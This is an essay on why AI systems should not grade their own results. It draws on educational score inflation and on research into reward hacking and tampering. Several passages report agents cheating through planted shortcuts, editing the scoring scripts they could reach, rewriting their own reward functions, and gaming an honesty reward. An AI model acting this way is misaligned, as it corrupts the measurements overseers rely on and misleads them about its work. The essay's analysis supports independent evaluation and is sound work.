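# Why AI systems should not grade outcomes they themselves produce

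## Who acts and who measures: the basic terms

Self-grading means that the person, firm or machine that produces a result also controls some part of how it is measured. Teachers do it when they mark their own pupils' exams, companies when they test their own products, and AI systems when they report that they have finished a job. A good score can then come from a good result or from a generous measurement, and a reader who sees only the score cannot tell which. Many trades routinely guard against this. Arnett (2019), in *Teachers shouldn’t have to be their students’ judges*, asks readers to imagine restaurant managers inspecting their own kitchens and gymnastics coaches scoring their own teams. Arnett points out that both situations normally have checks and balances, yet schools expect teachers to teach a class and then rate what it has learned.

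### The tutor and the exam

Suppose an AI tutor teaches a class fractions. The tutor writes a quiz, gives it before and after the course, marks it, and reports that the average score has risen from 60 to 85 out of 100. The school also gives the same pupils a fractions exam that somebody else writes and marks, and their average rises from 60 to 68. Researchers have made the same comparison with real teaching software.

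The school wants its pupils to know fractions. This is the outcome, the real change someone cares about. Nobody can observe it directly, so the school relies on a measure, which is any test, metric or judgement that serves as a sign of the outcome. The quiz and the exam are both measures of what the pupils know. The tutor is the producer, because its actions bring the outcome about. The grader is whoever decides how good the outcome is. The outside examiner is the grader for the exam, but the tutor grades the quiz, so there it is both producer and grader.

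Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion that someone draws from it, so a test can be valid for one conclusion and not for another. The *Testing Standards*, published by the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) and two other American associations, likewise applies the term to a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. The tutor's quiz may be excellent evidence that the pupils can now answer questions like those on the quiz, but poor evidence that they understand fractions much better than they did a month ago, which is what the school is paying for.

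### Splitting the gain

The two sets of scores fit into one line of arithmetic:

measured gain = real gain + inflation

The measured gain is the 25 points on the quiz. If the exam fairly measures what the pupils learned, the real gain is 8 points and the other 17, about two-thirds of the measured gain, are inflation. Inflation here means a rise in scores beyond the rise in what the scores are meant to show. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, made the same distinction between meaningful and inflated gains. They argued that traditional ways of validating a test are inadequate for gains made under pressure. A test can rank pupils well in an ordinary year and still mislead about how much they have improved once somebody has reason to push the scores up.

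The quiz score depends on both the teaching and the difficulty of the quiz, and the score alone can't separate the two. Arnett writes that when pupils do well on a teacher's own test, it is tempting for the teacher to credit the teaching without asking whether the test was too easy. When they do badly, the fault could lie in either. A second measure that the producer had no chance or reason to prepare for makes it possible to tell them apart. In *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, a handbook chapter on American school testing, Ho and Polikoff (2025) recommend that researchers, as a general practice, check gains on state tests against exams with lower stakes.

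The equation is true by definition, because inflation means the measured gain minus the real gain. The real gain is hard to estimate, and the figure of 8 rests on several assumptions.

One assumption is that a point on the quiz is worth the same as a point on the exam. This may not hold, even though both are scored out of 100 and both averages started at 60. If the exam had 60 very easy points and 40 very hard ones, nearly everyone would score around 60, and a rise of 8 would be a considerable achievement. Researchers therefore convert gains into standard deviations, which measure the usual spread of scores in a group. Where scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of pupils fall within one standard deviation of the average. Suppose that before the course the standard deviation was 20 points for the quiz and 10 for the exam. The quiz gain is then 25/20, or 1.25 standard deviations, the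 exam gain is 8/10, or 0.8, and inflation is the difference, 0.45. That is a little over a third of the reported gain, compared with about two-thirds when calculated from raw points.

On a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 standard deviations moves an average pupil ahead of about 58 per cent of the original group. Ho and Polikoff hold that an effect of this size is not small, and they attribute part of their disagreement with a more pessimistic 2011 review by the US National Research Council to different definitions of "small". Converting gains to standard deviations also makes the same learning look smaller on a less precise test, because random error widens the spread of scores.

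The calculation further assumes that the exam is a good sign of the outcome, and it may not be. If the exam skips something that the tutor taught well, such as placing fractions on a number line, the subtraction counts that learning as inflation. Going back to raw points, write *e* for the exam's own error:

exam gain = real gain + *e*

quiz gain − exam gain = inflation − *e*

If the exam misses 5 points of real learning, *e* is −5. The pupils really gained 13 points, and inflation was 12, not the 17 given by simple subtraction. A producer can fairly raise this objection, because the tutor knows exactly what it taught and an outside examiner may not. The objection is a reason to choose the exam carefully, perhaps with the producer's advice. It doesn't make the quiz more reliable, because the quiz's own error is still unknown.

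The same pupils, or randomly assigned groups, must also take both tests over the same period and try about equally hard before and after. A "real gain" means only that the pupils know more. Some of that gain may come from a good mathematics teacher, so to measure the tutor's contribution the school would need a comparable class that didn't use it.

### Four steps a producer may control

The tutor controls all four steps between what the pupils know and the reported figure of 85: choosing the measure, collecting the evidence, scoring it and reporting the result.

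An AI tutor that writes the quiz also chooses how learning is measured. If its lessons used shaded circles to show fractions, scores will probably rise more on a quiz full of shaded circles than on one made up of word problems.

Collecting the evidence means deciding who takes the quiz, when, and with how much help. Suppose five pupils in a class of thirty give up on the tutor while they are still scoring 60, and the other twenty-five average 85. The whole class averages about 81, but the final quiz shows an average of 85 because the five who left never take it.

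The tutor also has discretion in scoring, since it decides how much credit a half-right answer earns and whether to accept a correct answer in a form it did not teach. When it reports the results, it can lead with the results for fractions and leave out those for decimals, where scores did not change.

An arrangement counts as self-grading when the producer controls at least one of these steps, and controlling one can be enough to spoil the result. If the tutor writes the quiz, even a careful outside marker will give accurate marks on the wrong questions. A good exam is of little use if the tutor chooses which pupils take it. However, a producer can contribute to a step without controlling it. If the tutor gives its lesson records to the examiner, it does not control the evidence as long as the examiner can establish the same facts from another source.

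### Three kinds of self-grading in AI, and self-checking

A model judges its own answer when, for instance, the tutor works out 3/4 + 1/6 and then grades its own working. Everything happens in text, and the outcome is whether the answer is right. The same error can affect both the answer and the grade. A model that adds the top numbers together and the bottom numbers together will get 4/10 instead of 11/12, and if it grades by the same faulty rule, it will pass the answer.

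An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions, usually with software tools. For example, an AI tutor might teach a whole course and then report that the class has learned fractions. In doing so, it judges the effects of its own actions. The outcome is what the children know, which is outside the system, so the tutor has to gather evidence of it. The tutor may also be able to change that evidence, for instance if it has access to the school's mark book.

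A developer judges its own model when the company that built the tutor tests it and publishes the scores. The producer is now a firm selling a product, with customers and investors. Even if its staff run every test honestly, the company still chooses the tests and decides which results to publish.

In self-checking, by contrast, a system looks for its own mistakes and nobody else relies on the verdict. The tutor checks itself when it reworks a sum before showing it to a pupil, or when it uses a few quick questions to decide whether to repeat a lesson. No one has reason to object, because catching a mistake helps the pupil and missing one generally leaves them no worse off than if the tutor hadn't checked. But the same questions, marked the same way, become self-grading when the head teacher uses the results to decide whether to renew the tutor's contract, because someone else is now acting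 on the score.

In practice, it can be hard to tell checking work from grading it. An agent that checks its work, finds nothing wrong and announces that the job is done has done both in a single message, because its user will take the announcement as a verdict. A developer that trains a model on the model's own ratings also relies on them as grades, even if no customer ever sees them.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

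Social scientists have long had two maxims about what happens to a measure once people want it to come out well. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist and a founder of programme evaluation, stated one of them in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he presented at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974. Campbell wrote that the more people base decisions on a numerical social indicator, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". Heavy reliance on the indicator also makes it more likely to distort the very activity it is there to track. Campbell's law thus covers damage to both the measure and the work being measured.

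Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces it to a paper that the British economist Charles Goodhart gave at the bank's Sydney conference in July 1975. Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when policymakers try to use it as a means of control. Central banks in the early 1970s wanted to hold down prices, and each tended to target the measure of the money supply that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes the sentence as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation.

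The best-known version of Goodhart's law is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It leaves out Goodhart's "tend to". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write that later writers have broadened the law until its meaning is perhaps ambiguous, and that Campbell arguably stated it first.

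Neither maxim is a law like those of physics, and Campbell described the supporting evidence as mostly anecdotal. Real improvement is also possible when a measure is under pressure. Ho and Polikoff review two studies of No Child Left Behind, the 2001 American statute that attached consequences for schools to test scores. On a low-stakes national test, both studies found gains of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation in elementary mathematics, though they found no effect in some other grades and subjects. The equation allows for a target to produce both real gains and inflated scores.

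Self-grading overlaps with these laws, but both laws also cover cases where the people under pressure to improve a measure have no hand in the measuring. AI benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions developers use to compare models, can go wrong in this way even when outsiders write and mark them. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) argue in *Machine Psychometrics* that as a benchmark gains influence, developers optimise their systems for it, until the scores may reflect familiarity with the benchmark more than the ability behind it. Those developers still have to change the model to raise its score. Self-grading adds a further problem, because a producer that also controls the measure can raise the score without changing the outcome being measured.

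One of Campbell's examples shows the difference. Some American police departments came under pressure to improve their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solve. A department that receives 100 complaints and solves 30 has a rate of 30 per cent. If it records only 60 of the complaints, including all 30 it solved, the rate rises to 50 per cent even though it has solved no more crimes. Campbell noted that such evasions are hard to check because no independent record of the complaints exists. The target gave departments a motive to leave out complaints, but they were able to do so because they kept the records themselves.

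Self-grading can also mislead without any pressure on the score. If the tutor's model of fractions leaves out improper fractions such as 7/4, both its lessons and its quiz will omit them, and the score will be high even though nobody meant to inflate it. Neither law covers this case, because both describe what happens when people put pressure on a measure. The two problems therefore need different remedies. Fresh or secret questions make it harder to train for a test, but they achieve little if the producer writes them.

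Handing a step of the measurement to another party helps only if that party does not share the producer's wish for a good score. Goodhart argues that governments and central banks often want to show they have met the targets they set, and may tolerate manipulation to claim success. A school that has told parents that its new tutor is working well is in much the same position when the exam results arrive.

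## The argument against self-grading, premise by premise

The case against self-grading rests on four premises:

1. A measure captures the outcome imperfectly.
2. A system that people train, select or instruct to raise the reported result will use ways of raising the measure that leave the outcome unchanged, wherever these are cheaper than real improvement.
3. Control over the measurement adds more of these ways and removes the evidence that would expose them.
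4. Someone who sees only the report cannot separate real gains from inflated ones.

If all four premises hold, a producer's report of its own success is weak evidence of that success. The work itself may still be good. An AI tutor that marks its own quiz may be an excellent teacher, but the school can't learn that from the marks it gives.

### What a measure leaves out

Few people would dispute the first premise for anything as broad as learning. It also seems to hold for the tests that developers use on AI models. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) compared the questions in OLMES, a standard set of language-model benchmarks, with a survey of 1,500 workers about where they wanted help from AI. The questions very seldom drew on the kinds of work those workers wanted improved. Workers' wishes are only one standard of value, as the researchers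 acknowledge, but a higher OLMES score would be weak evidence of progress by that standard.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that the gap widens as AI agents gain tools. Each pair of tools can go wrong in its own way, and 10 tools make 45 pairs while 100 make 4,950. Testing budgets grow more slowly than the number of pairs, so the share of possible faults that tests cover falls towards zero. However, this count gives every fault equal weight, and many pairs may hardly matter. Wang and Huang also grant that work on a tested quality can improve an untested one.

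The premise fails where a test covers everything that matters. Wang and Huang exclude such cases from their theory and name formal verification as a possible example. If the outcome is simply a valid proof of a stated theorem, and a computer can check every step, the argument against self-grading does not apply.

### A small model of effort

The second premise has a standard economic model behind it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. A cut-down version needs two kinds of effort. Effort *a* improves the outcome, and effort *m* raises the score alone:

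score = *a* + *k*·*m*

cost = (*a*² + *m*²)/2

Here *k* is the number of points that one unit of *m* adds to the score. The squares mean that each further unit of effort costs more than the last. Suppose the producer earns a reward *b* for every point. It will add effort of each kind until the next unit costs as much as it earns. For real effort this happens at *a* = *b*, and for effort on the measure at *m* = *b*·*k*. Putting these into the first line gives

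score = *b* + *k*²·*b* = *b*(1 + *k*²)

Only the first *b* is real, so the real share of the gain is 1/(1 + *k*²). With a reward of 10 per point, the figures are:

| *k* | Real effort | Effort on the measure | Score | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 80% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 20% |

The real share depends only on *k*, because the reward cancels out. Control over measurement raises *k*. A tutor that never sees the exam can drill its pupils in exam technique, which takes time and gains a few points. A tutor that writes the quiz can gain more by choosing easier questions. Giving pupils the answers takes very little effort for each point gained. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who did this on a statewide test in 1989 to get a better performance rating.

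In the table, real effort never falls because the two kinds of effort have separate costs, so the pupils lose nothing and the school is only misinformed. Holmstrom and Milgrom concentrate on workers who divide a single stock of attention, so that the cost depends on *a* + *m*. These workers put all their effort wherever a unit earns more, which is the outcome when *k* is below 1 and the measure when *k* is above 1. Most real producers probably fall between these two cases.

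A buyer could also respond by lowering the reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without any incentive. Suppose the producer would put in 10 units of real effort without a reward, and *k* is 2. A reward of 10 per point then produces a score of 60, of which 20 is real. A reward of 1 produces a score of 15, of which 11 is real. The lower reward makes the score far more trustworthy but cuts real effort by nearly half. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that where the unmeasured part of a job is essential, the best contract can be a fixed wage with no incentive at all. A school that must decide whether to renew the tutor's contract cannot do this, because renewal is itself a reward. But it can restrict what the tutor may do, for example by taking the quiz away from the tutor, and Holmstrom and Milgrom regard such restrictions as substitutes for incentives.

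### Hackable proxies

In machine learning the second premise goes by the name of reward hacking. Developers often train a system by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and receives a numerical reward. They can seldom write down the reward they truly want, so they use a stand-in, or proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when this is risky. Call a rule for choosing actions a policy, written π, and let *J*(π) be the reward it earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, for which

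*J*proxy(π) < *J*proxy(π′) and *J*true(π) > *J*true(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy and makes the real result worse.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner values the two rooms more. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the robot can't score higher by cleaning fewer rooms, unless it may act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60 per cent of the time and does nothing else, while another cleans it 50 per cent of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy scores higher on the proxy (0.6 against 0.5), although the second cleans more rooms on average (1.5 against 0.6). Skalse and colleagues proved that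 when every random policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

According to an earlier theorem, useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem's conditions, which had admitted cases that are too simple. For example, if there are only two policies and one is truly better, any proxy that distinguishes them must either agree with the true ranking or reverse it.

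A hackable proxy need not do harm. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". They describe an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which training on flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability does not show whether the trained policy is beneficial or detrimental. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore proposes a definition with a threshold. As *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) states it, hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, but optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than that policy achieved.

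Neither definition fits self-grading exactly. If a tutor reports a gain of 25 points when its pupils gained 8, the pupils are still better off than before, so the tutor has not crossed the threshold. But the school has paid for about three times the gain it got. Self-grading can therefore mislead a reader well before reward hacking in this sense begins.

Current AI agents do often take shortcuts. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on hard assignments that called for honest work, most of them with a planted clue to a shortcut, such as a file containing the answer. Overall cheating scores across ten categories ran from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok 4.7. In one run, after a checking tool had rejected seven of its protein designs, Claude Opus 5 found a colleague's designs, wrote that it should not look at or copy them, and opened the file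 in its next command. Reminders to work honestly could cut cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it. Cheating also varied by task, and Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every knowledge-work episode but in 2 per cent of board games. The second premise is therefore safer as a claim about agents' general tendency than as a prediction about any one agent.

### Control over the measurement

The agents in *CheatBench* mostly looked for answers and did not alter the grading. The third premise concerns producers that can alter it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish the reward an agent observes from the reward its designers intend. They define reward tampering as inappropriate influence by the agent on the process that produces the observed reward, and divide it into two forms.

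An agent that controls scoring can tamper with the reward function, the program that turns information into a score. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid on which an agent should gather diamonds and leave rocks alone. Two squares change how many points the program gives for diamonds and for rocks. The highest-scoring plan is to set both values to plus one and then collect rocks and diamonds alike. An agent that controls the collection of evidence can tamper with the function's input instead. In one of their hypothetical cases, a self-driving car finds a bug that makes its GPS receiver show it at the destination, and stops driving.

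Everitt and colleagues do not count ordinary gaming as tampering, because the agent exploits a badly chosen reward without touching the process. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and find the boundary somewhat imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering too. Wang and Huang similarly distinguish gaming a fixed evaluation from degrading the evaluation itself, for instance by producing work that is harder to assess. They conjecture, but have not proved, that agents move from gaming the evaluation to degrading it above some level of capability.

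Experiments show that tampering can happen, but they provide less evidence of how common it is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews work by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. Some models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to, though this happened in under 1 per cent of trials. According to the review, such a sequence of tasks may not arise naturally in training.

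In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) found a much higher rate in a more ordinary setup. They asked agents to improve a machine-learning model and left the scoring script in a folder that the agents could edit. The agent changed the scoring in half of the runs, although its instructions did not suggest doing so. When the researchers scored the work with an untouched outside copy of the script, none of these changes affected the result. This protection increased the typical running time by roughly 25 to 31 per cent.

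The evidence is modest because the language models were small and each set of runs pooled two agent designs. A rate of one half with both models could mean that one design always edited the script and the other never did. The study's scripted attacks are more instructive. One edited the scorer and another copied the hidden test data. Locking the scorer or the data stopped only the attack on that part, and stopping both attacks required both locks. Taking one step of measurement away from a producer therefore does not protect the other steps.

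Atinafu and Cohen could detect the inflation because they had a second score, calculated with code the agent couldn't reach. If a project's only scorer sits in the agent's own folder, there is no other score to compare with the altered one. This missing evidence is part of the third premise, and it makes self-grading worse than ordinary gaming.

Everitt and colleagues doubt that barriers will be enough in the long run, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most of them. They would rather build agents that have nothing to gain from tampering. For example, an agent can judge all its plans by its current reward function, so that changing the function later would not make any plan look better. Their proofs depend on assumptions that real systems may not meet, and they don't settle how to choose a good reward. Their doubt about barriers is fair, but it is equally a reason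 not to trust the own report of an agent that capable.

### When a report carries no information

The fourth premise is about the reader. Suppose a school thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the tutor improves learning, which is odds of 3 to 7. The tutor then reports that its pupils are better at fractions. By Bayes' rule, the school should multiply its odds by the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of this report if learning improved ÷ chance of this report if it did not

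A grader that always says "better" is certain to say it whether the course worked or failed, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 7. The school should still put the chance that the course worked at 30 per cent. Adding that the grader is 99 per cent certain, or supplying ten pages of reasons, makes no difference if it would have written the same about a failed course.

If an outside examiner says "better" 90 per cent of the time when learning improved and 20 per cent of the time when it did not, that report is 4.5 times as likely after an improvement as after none. It raises the school's estimate that learning improved from 30 per cent to about 66 per cent. A self-grader that always reports a real success and admits to one failure in ten also says "better" after 90 per cent of failures. Its "better" is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely after a success as after a failure, and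 raises the estimate only to 32 per cent. Its "no better" is conclusive because it never says so after a success, so its reports of failure deserve more belief than its reports of success.

These calculations require the reader to know how often the grader approves failed work. Researchers can measure this rate for an AI grader by giving it work whose quality they have already established, but a school with one report can't. In the effort model, too, inflation would do little harm if its size were known. A school that knew *k* was 2 could divide any reported score by five to get the exact real gain. Without *k*, a score of 50 might come from 10 units of real work or from 50.

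### Honest producers

The argument applies even to a producer that has no intention of cheating. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" to mean any search that tends to move towards higher proxy reward, which can happen without any intent. Wang and Huang likewise require only that an agent behave as if it were maximising its score.

Selection by a buyer can do the same. Suppose three tutors each raise their pupils' real knowledge by 8 points, and each honestly writes the best quiz it can. By chance the quizzes exaggerate the gain by 2, 7 and 17 points, so the tutors report gains of 10, 15 and 25. The school buys the third tutor. Nobody has lied, yet about two-thirds of the gain it reports is exaggeration, and other developers now have a reason to copy its quiz. A teacher who rounds up a borderline mark out of kindness isn't cheating in any ordinary sense either. Shared blind spots, like the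 tutor's omission of improper fractions, arise without any motive.

The conclusion is somewhat narrower for honest producers. If nobody selects or rewards them by their scores, and their grading mistakes are unrelated to their mistakes in the work, their reports will be noisy but should not be biased in either direction. That is a good reason to trust the results of a private diagnostic quiz more than results from the same quiz in a sales brochure.

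### What the producer knows

A more serious objection is that the producer usually knows most about its own work. A tutor has seen every answer that every pupil gave, while an examiner sees only one afternoon's paper. Excluding the producer loses that knowledge, and a poor outside exam can be less accurate than a slightly generous quiz. In the effort model, self-grading does almost no harm where a score is very hard to raise without improving the outcome. At *k* = 0.1, 99 per cent of the gain is real.

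But the producer's knowledge helps the reader only if its report varies with that knowledge. Even if the grader that always says "better" knew exactly how every pupil was doing, its report would still have a likelihood ratio of 1. The objection therefore shows that outsiders should use what the producer knows, including its advice on the exam and any records they can check, but not that they should rely on the tutor's verdict alone.

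### Penalties and random checks

Tax authorities let people report their own income, check some of the returns, and punish those who lie. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when a similar arrangement succeeds for harmful acts such as pollution. An authority examines a fraction *p* of those who report nothing, and imposes a penalty *s* on any it finds to have done harm. Those who own up pay a smaller sum *r* and escape examination. People will report themselves if

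*r* ≤ *p*·*s*

With a 10 per cent chance of examination and a penalty of $10,000, a firm will confess if confessing costs no more than $1,000. Self-reporting also saves the authority money. Suppose 300 firms out of 1,000 pollute and each examination costs $500. Without self-reporting, the authority examines 100 firms for $50,000. With it, the 300 polluters confess, and the authority examines 70 of the remaining 700 for $35,000. Deterrence is unchanged, because polluting still costs a firm $1,000 on average. Kaplow and Shavell prove that in their model the best scheme with self-reporting is always better than the best scheme without it.

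The same reasoning applies to a producer tempted to exaggerate. If an inflated score would win a tutor's developer a $50,000 contract, and the most it could lose if caught is $400,000, an outsider must check at least one report in eight. This objection narrows the conclusion more than any other. A producer may grade most of its own work if someone else can regrade any of it and does regrade some.

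A penalty deters only exaggeration the producer is aware of, so it does nothing about blind spots. For an AI system, the penalty would have to come through training, which creates another score to game. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back a training run in which agents had learned, among other things, to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Kaplow and Shavell's basic model also assumes that an examination reveals the truth, but an inspector who checked the tutor by giving the tutor's own quiz again would find the same 25-point gain every time.

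## How test scores rise faster than learning

In 1951 E. F. Lindquist, a pioneer of standardised achievement tests in the United States, warned that wide and continued use of a test would weaken the link between its scores and the abilities schools want. Because high scores are rewarded and low scores penalised, he argued, whatever the test measures tends "to become the real objective of instruction". Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, quotes the warning and notes that very little depended on test scores at the time. In the 1990s Kentucky and many other states began to reward or punish schools for changes in their scores, and many states later used test scores to judge individual teachers.

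Lindquist was describing what researchers now call score inflation. It can happen without dishonesty, and even when outsiders write and mark the test, so using outsiders is not enough to make a score trustworthy.

### A small and predictable sample

A test can cover only a small part of a large subject. *Measuring Up* (Koretz, 2008) gives the example of a magazine that wants interns with large vocabularies. It can't test every word, so it picks 40 that some applicants will know and others won't, such as "feckless".

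Suppose there are 10,000 words of about this difficulty, and an applicant knows 5,000 of them. The applicant should get about 20 of the 40 right, and the magazine will correctly estimate a vocabulary of 20/40 × 10,000, or 5,000 words. Now suppose somebody who has seen the test teaches the applicant the 20 missing words just beforehand. The score rises to 40 out of 40, and the estimate rises by 250 for each word taught, to 10,000, but the applicant knows only 5,020 words.

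Koretz stresses that nothing was wrong with the test. The 40 words were worth knowing, and the applicant now knows them, but the score can no longer be used to estimate how many of the other 9,960 the applicant knows. A teacher who tests the class on last week's word list doesn't have this problem, because the teacher only wants to know whether the students learned that list.

Teachers seldom see a state exam in advance, but past exams are nearly as useful if each year's exam resembles the last. Koretz describes a study by Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz of mathematics tests in New York and Massachusetts from 2006 to 2008. Over the three years, New York's eighth-grade test, for pupils of about 13, covered only 58 per cent of the state's official learning goals, compared with 90 per cent for the Massachusetts eighth-grade test. One New York algebra goal was tested six times in four years, and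 another was never tested.

The questions were predictable too. Over four years, New York's seventh-grade test had five questions on comparing numbers in scientific notation, and four of them asked pupils to pick the largest of four numbers. Given 3.2 × 10⁵, 7.1 × 10⁴, 4.5 × 10⁵ and 9.9 × 10³, a pupil can find the two numbers with the largest raised digit and choose the one that starts with the larger number. This gives the right answer, 4.5 × 10⁵, even if the pupil doesn't know what an exponent is.

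Test makers have reasons to keep questions similar from year to year. Adapting an old question costs less than writing a new one, and teachers and parents protest when an important exam surprises them. Similar questions also reduce random error when comparing one year's scores with the next. But Koretz argues that they bias the comparison, because teachers under pressure can learn the pattern and teach to it.

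### Seven kinds of preparation

Koretz and colleagues divide test preparation into seven kinds. Supporters of testing hope for three of these: better teaching methods, more time spent teaching, and harder work by teachers and pupils. Up to a point, all three should produce real learning that also raises scores on other tests.

The fourth kind, reallocation, means moving lessons and homework towards what the test covers. Koretz explains its effect by giving each part of a subject two weights, one for its importance to the conclusion people want to draw and one for its influence on the score. If *w* is the first weight, *t* the second and Δ the change in pupils' mastery of that part, then, adding up over all the parts,

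real gain = Σ *w*·Δ

score gain = Σ *t*·Δ

inflation = Σ (*t* − *w*)·Δ

If algebra and geometry matter equally but algebra makes up 90 per cent of the test, a teacher can raise scores by moving time from geometry to algebra. Mastery of algebra might rise from 60 to 80 while mastery of geometry falls from 60 to 50. The score would rise by 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10, or 17 points. The real gain would be 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10, or 5 points, and the other 12 would be inflation. If algebra mattered nine times as much as geometry, the same change would cause no inflation.

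Alignment, the fifth kind, means matching both the lessons and the test to a state's official standards. Many people think it protects against score inflation. Koretz calls it "just reallocation by another name", because a test of the standards is still a small sample of what pupils should know.

The sixth kind is coaching, which focuses on incidental details of the test, such as the format of its questions. A little coaching can make scores more accurate, for instance if young children have never used a machine-read answer sheet. More often it wastes time or inflates scores. Reallocation teaches pupils the material on the test, but coaching can make them seem to know even that material better than they do.

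Koretz's example is Pythagoras's theorem. In a right-angled triangle with shorter sides *a* and *b* and longest side *c*, *a*² + *b*² = *c*². A few sets of whole numbers fit, such as 3, 4 and 5, since 9 + 16 = 25. One preparation book for the Massachusetts exams suggested memorising the most common of these "Pythagorean triples". A pupil who does so and meets shorter sides of 6 and 8 will recognise 3 and 4 doubled, and answer 10. With shorter sides of 5 and 6, the answer is √61, or about 7.8, and the memorised triples don't help. With 4 and 5, the pupil may even complete the familiar triple and answer 3, when the correct length is about 6.4. This pupil would get full marks on four exam questions built on triples without being able to use the theorem.

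Cheating, the seventh kind, includes giving pupils the answers in advance and altering their marks afterwards. It raises separate questions about who holds the papers.

### A district goes back to its old test

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) was the first study to measure score inflation directly. It examined a large, poor, urban school district that the researchers had agreed not to name. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test, "Test C", until spring 1986, then switched to a fairly similar one, "Test B". In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders, aged about eight or nine, in 36 randomly chosen schools.

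The scores are grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is average for a pupil seven months into third grade, and 0.1 represents one month of a ten-month school year. These are the mathematics results for the middle-ranking school:

| Year | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | C, in its last year as the district's test | 4.25 |
| 1987 | B, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | B, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
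| 1990 | C, given again by the researchers | 3.83 |

The published scores dipped in 1987 and then recovered, but the schools had slipped by about four months on the old test since teachers stopped preparing pupils for it. Test C's national averages were also seven years older than Test B's. Test C's 1990 score comes to 3.7 against newer averages, six months below the score on Test B.

Across five comparisons in mathematics, the gap ranged from four to eight months. Koretz later summarized it as half a school year by the end of third grade, which is a fair middle figure. Schools also varied widely around these averages. In five of the 36 schools, the score on Test C was at least a year lower than on Test B, and in one it was more than three years lower. A parent comparing schools by their published results could have been badly misled.

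The reading results were less consistent. The middle-ranking school had again lost about four months on Test C since 1986, but in 1990 it did about equally well on both tests. Changes in the population don't explain the overall decline, because the average school's share of minority pupils had barely changed.

### Kentucky, Texas and other states

Later researchers mostly compared state tests with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme that tests samples of pupils across the country. NAEP publishes no scores for individual pupils or schools, so teachers have little reason to prepare for it. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, which lets the whole test cover much more of the subject.

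Kentucky is a useful case because its legislature required the state test to follow NAEP's description of each subject. In the programme's first two years, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on NAEP. After three years, the state's mathematics gains in fourth and eighth grade were about four times those on NAEP. Most of the state test's questions asked pupils to write an answer or carry out a task, so the inflation did not come from multiple-choice tricks alone. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) surveyed Kentucky's teachers, who attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills.

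Scores on the Texas state test rose so much that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with those on NAEP, a national test. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the racial or ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. The state test exaggerated the progress in Texas, though some of it was real. In mathematics, Texas fourth-graders gained more on NAEP than fourth-graders in the country as a whole.

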